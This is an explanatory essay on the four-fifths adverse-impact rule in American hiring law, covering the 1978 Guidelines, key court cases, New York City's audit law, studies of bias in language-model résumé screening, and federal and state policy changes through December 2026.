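American employers compared selection rates decades before anyone trained a classifier on hiring records. The 0.8 threshold comes from rules that federal agencies wrote for employers in 1978. The rules mainly concern the statistical rate, but the make-up of the applicant pool also matters, because employers can change it and courts have to decide which pool to compare a workforce with.

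### The four-fifths guideline

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers at the time relied heavily on hiring tests, and the agencies that enforced the law disagreed about which tests were legal. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies settled on a common position in the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*.

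Section 4D of the EEOC (2024) text compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest group's rate. Agencies will generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of "adverse impact", but not a rate above four-fifths. The text doesn't address a ratio of exactly four-fifths, which the firm in the earlier table has. The Guidelines list sexes and races separately, with no category for combinations such as Black women.

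The word "generally" allows for exceptions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from employers who used the same procedure in similar circumstances.

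Two more exceptions concern the applicant pool. There may be adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8 if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying, and there may be none when the ratio is below 0.8 if special recruiting made the pool unusual. The firm's table shows why both exceptions are needed.

| | Women who apply | Women accepted | Representation rate | Statistical rate |
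|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 200 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 40 women whom the firm would have rejected stay away | 160 | 32 | 0.20 | 1 |
| A recruiting drive brings 200 more women | 400 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

Discouraging women from applying gives the firm a perfect statistical rate, even though it hires no more women. The recruiting drive adds 16 women to the firm's hires, but the firm then fails the four-fifths comparison. The Guidelines leave such cases to the agencies' judgment and provide no formula for correcting the ratio.

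If an employer keeps no records, agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact when a group's share of the jobs is lower than its share of the relevant labor market. This makes poor record-keeping risky, since an employer with equal selection rates could not prove that they were equal.

### Why the agencies wanted a simple threshold

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* traces the 80% figure to guidance California issued in 1972. It found no official reason for choosing that number, but it quotes an account of the meeting where the number emerged. Some participants wanted 70% and others 90%. They also wanted a statistical test, but the state's staff were not equipped to run one, so the ratio became a first step for deciding when a proper test was worthwhile.

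The federal agencies also needed a way to choose which cases to pursue. In 1978 the EEOC was handling up to an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. Anyone can calculate a ratio from four counts, and employers know in advance roughly what will attract attention. These are good reasons to use a ratio for screening, where a mistake leads to an unneeded investigation or a missed case rather than a wrong verdict.

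The rule is harder to defend as a measure of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women. The first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had selected one more woman and one fewer man, its selection rate would have been higher for women than for men.

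Raghavan and Kim call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the first firm. They are right, but the evidence there is still weak. By a standard chi-squared test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time, twice the usual 5% cutoff. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, that probability would be below one in a million.

They also object to developers using the ratio as a target when building a hiring tool. A court reviews a completed process, often with limited data, while a developer can also check how well the tool predicts performance in each group and whether the training data represent the people who will apply. A tool built only to reach a ratio of 0.8 could do so by choosing poorly among members of the disadvantaged group, like the firm in the earlier example that accepted 40 women at random.

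### From a ratio to a finding of discrimination

Computer scientists often say that a dataset "has disparate impact" when the ratio is 0.8 or less. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* separates this metric from three legal meanings of the phrase: a body of law, the reasoning which that law requires, and a court's or regulator's conclusion that someone broke the law. The four-fifths comparison is at most one piece of evidence near the start of that reasoning. It is also specific to employment. American fair lending regulations do not mention it in connection with disparate impact, so a ratio of 0.8 for loans has no special legal standing.

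The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to doing the job. The Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII even without an intent to discriminate.

Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

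1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift 40 kilograms, and 90% of men pass but only 45% of women. The ratio of these pass rates, 0.5, is strong evidence at the first step if enough people took the test. The warehouse could win at the second step by showing that its workers regularly lift that much. It could still lose at the third if a cheap trolley would let people do the job equally well without the lifting.

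In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a low ratio was not enough to establish liability. On a New Haven fire department exam for promotion to captain, 64% of White candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit, and the firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them. It accepted that the pass rates met the first step of a disparate-impact claim, but the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had rejected an equally good alternative.

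A high ratio doesn't protect an employer either. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with 0.3% of White officers' tests. The statistical rate was 0.99 for passing, far above four-fifths, but about 0.2 for failing. The appeals court relied on a test of statistical significance and found that the officers had met the first step.

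It also matters whether the ratio covers one stage of hiring or the whole process. Under the Guidelines, agencies will usually not examine each part of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 White candidates (14%), so Black candidates did better overall. The Supreme Court held that this result was no defense against a claim by those who had failed the test. Workers can therefore challenge a single test even when the agencies, under their own enforcement policy, would usually not examine it.

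### Which pool to compare with

A selection rate needs a denominator, and applicant records do not always provide a good one. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* gives the example of hiring firefighters for Brooklyn. An analyst could compare the ratio of women to men among the firefighters with the ratio in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. If everyone in the chosen population counts as an applicant, the product identity shows that dividing the firefighters' ratio by the population's ratio gives the ratio of selection rates. Changing the population therefore changes the statistical rate, even though the same people have the jobs.

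The Supreme Court faced this choice in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, a suburban St. Louis district, hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The trial court had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and found no pattern of discrimination. The Supreme Court said the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labor market.

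But the justices could not settle where that market ended. The city of St. Louis was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, so it may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The figures with and without the city were very different:

| Labor market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Implied ratio of hiring rates | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
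| St. Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| County and city | 15.4% | 62 | 0.21 | 6.5 |

The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious, so the choice of labor market could decide the case. It sent the question of which market to use back to the trial court. The implied ratio is below 0.8 in both rows, another example of how the four-fifths comparison and a significance test can give different results for the same hires. *Hazelwood* concerned intentional discrimination, but disparate-impact cases have used the same reasoning about labor markets.

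*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) applied it to salmon canneries in Alaska. Most workers on the cannery lines were nonwhite, and most workers in the other jobs, many of which were skilled, were White. An appeals court had found this contrast enough for the first step. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the share of nonwhite workers on the lines is little evidence of how many qualified nonwhite people were available for the other jobs. Suppose 90% of a company's warehouse staff and 10% of its accountants are Black. If 10% of the qualified applicants for the accounting jobs were Black, the statistical rate for those jobs is 1.

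The Court also worried that employers could escape liability under the lower court's approach only by adopting quotas. It required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. In 1991, Congress kept that requirement, with an exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated for analysis, but it reversed a different part of the decision by making employers prove that a practice is justified.

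Comparing hires with qualified applicants can also mislead, because it misses practices that influence who gets into the pool. The cannery workers had also complained of two such practices, nepotism and separate hiring channels for different jobs. If a company fills jobs through its employees' friends, its applicants may resemble its staff and its selection rates may be equal. A comparison with the labor market can reveal this problem.

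### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates before using the tool.

The audit's main measure is the "impact ratio", a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. The smallest impact ratio is the statistical rate for selection. Unlike the federal Guidelines, the city's rules require ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, as well as for each attribute alone. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though Title VII and other discrimination laws still apply.

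When a tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers, from whom employers usually choose. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it interviews about 6% of men and 4% of women, for a ratio of 0.66.

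An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the auditor's reason, the category's size, and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. The exception is sensible because a very small category can otherwise set the standard for everyone else. If three of the five people in a category are selected, its rate of 60% can become the standard, and a large category with a rate of 20% then gets an impact ratio of 0.33.

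But the precision of a selection rate depends mainly on the number of people in the category, not its share of the pool. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people (1.9%). If 16% of them were selected, against 20% of a much larger category, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.72 to 0.89, which is narrow enough to be useful. In a pool of 500, the auditor could not leave out a category of 10 people (2%), even though one decision would change its selection rate by ten percentage points. A minimum number of people would work better than a minimum share for deciding which categories to leave out.

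The law has produced few published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough to require an audit, and outsiders can't check that decision. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

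Enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Candidates rarely know that software screened them, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that companies are complying.

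### Testing language models that screen applicants

Researchers can audit a hiring tool without an employer's records by giving it matched applications that differ only in a name or a stated sex. Every résumé appears in each version, so the groups are the same size and the representation rate is 1. The groups are also equally qualified, so a low statistical rate cannot be due to differences in qualifications.

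Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank documents by how closely they match a query. They combined more than 500 résumés with names associated with Black or White men or women, and matched them to more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favored White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These figures measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was, so they can't be compared with the four-fifths threshold.

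*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) found the opposite pattern by sex. The study asked 22 chatbot models to choose between two résumés, one with a male name and one with a female name, for jobs in 70 professions. It swapped the names so that each résumé appeared with both. Over about 30,800 decisions, the models picked the female name 56.9% of the time and the male name 43.1%, a statistical rate of 0.76. Most models also tended to favor whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so an employer would have to control for order before attributing a gap to the names.

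The realism of the test also matters. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective, the models favored Black over White candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rate. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every case.

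The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not settle which groups language models favor, and newer systems have since replaced the ones they tested. They do show that an audit of one model with one prompt is weak evidence about another. Matched tests also leave out real differences between applicants, such as career breaks, that a tool might penalize. An audit of actual applicants includes those differences but can't easily separate the tool's effect from differences in qualifications, so an employer would learn more by doing both.

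### Federal policy in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but Congress has not repealed it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which, according to the National Association of Realtors, tells agencies to give such enforcement low priority and asks the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that disparate-impact liability forces employers to rebalance outcomes by race.

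The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter to the agency from Representative Bobby Scott. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, made the most detailed argument in its opinion of June 9, 2026. The opinion concludes that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, which pressures employers to make decisions by race. Under its reading, a disparate impact matters only as a sign of probable intentional discrimination. It presumes that tests and background checks are job-related, and it requires an employer to show only that a practice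 rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The concern about incentives is partly justified. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can fix a bad test, but it can also reach 0.8 by favoring applicants from the group with the lower selection rate, which Title VII prohibits. The statute has banned different cutoff scores by race or sex since 1991, so a classifier that used separate thresholds to achieve parity would be unlawful in hiring. In *Ricci*, the employer responded to a low ratio by making a decision based on race.

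The presumption that tests are job-related is harder to defend under the statute, because Congress decided in 1991 that the employer must prove that a test is job-related. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the enforcement agencies made a related objection. They also argue that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

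The opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It is not a court ruling, and workers can still sue employers. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, said that courts continued to cite the Guidelines. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. That claim relies on a separate age discrimination law, which the Guidelines do not cover.

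The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. On that timetable, the four-fifths text is still in force in December 2026. Its removal would not end disparate-impact claims and, according to the EEOC's plan, would not affect how the other agencies apply the Guidelines. Employers would still need to prove in court that a test is valid, but they would lose an official method for doing so.

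The EEOC has already withdrawn narrower advice. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

### State rules and the loss of federal data

Several states have moved in the other direction. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems and required employers to keep the related data for four years. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that also apply to automated tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, intended or not, and has required them to tell workers when they use it. Because of these rules and New York City's audits, a national employer may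 still need to calculate selection rates even if no federal agency asks for them.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers who are unsure whether to keep testing their screening tools for unequal effects. They could be exposed to private and state claims if they stop, but continuing could produce evidence that they considered race. The National Law Review article recommends continuing, with lawyers directing the analysis so that it stays confidential. That may protect the employer, but it also keeps the results from applicants and researchers.

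Outsiders will have less data. On December 8, 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that companies had misused the data to favor some groups and that the agency could still subpoena figures for an investigation. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove.

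These reports cover the people who hold jobs, not those who applied, so no one could calculate a statistical rate from them alone. Investigators could compare them with the labor market, as in *Hazelwood*, to decide where to look for applicant records. The Guidelines require employers to keep those records, but the EEOC plans to end that requirement too, through a separate proposal that must first go through public comment.
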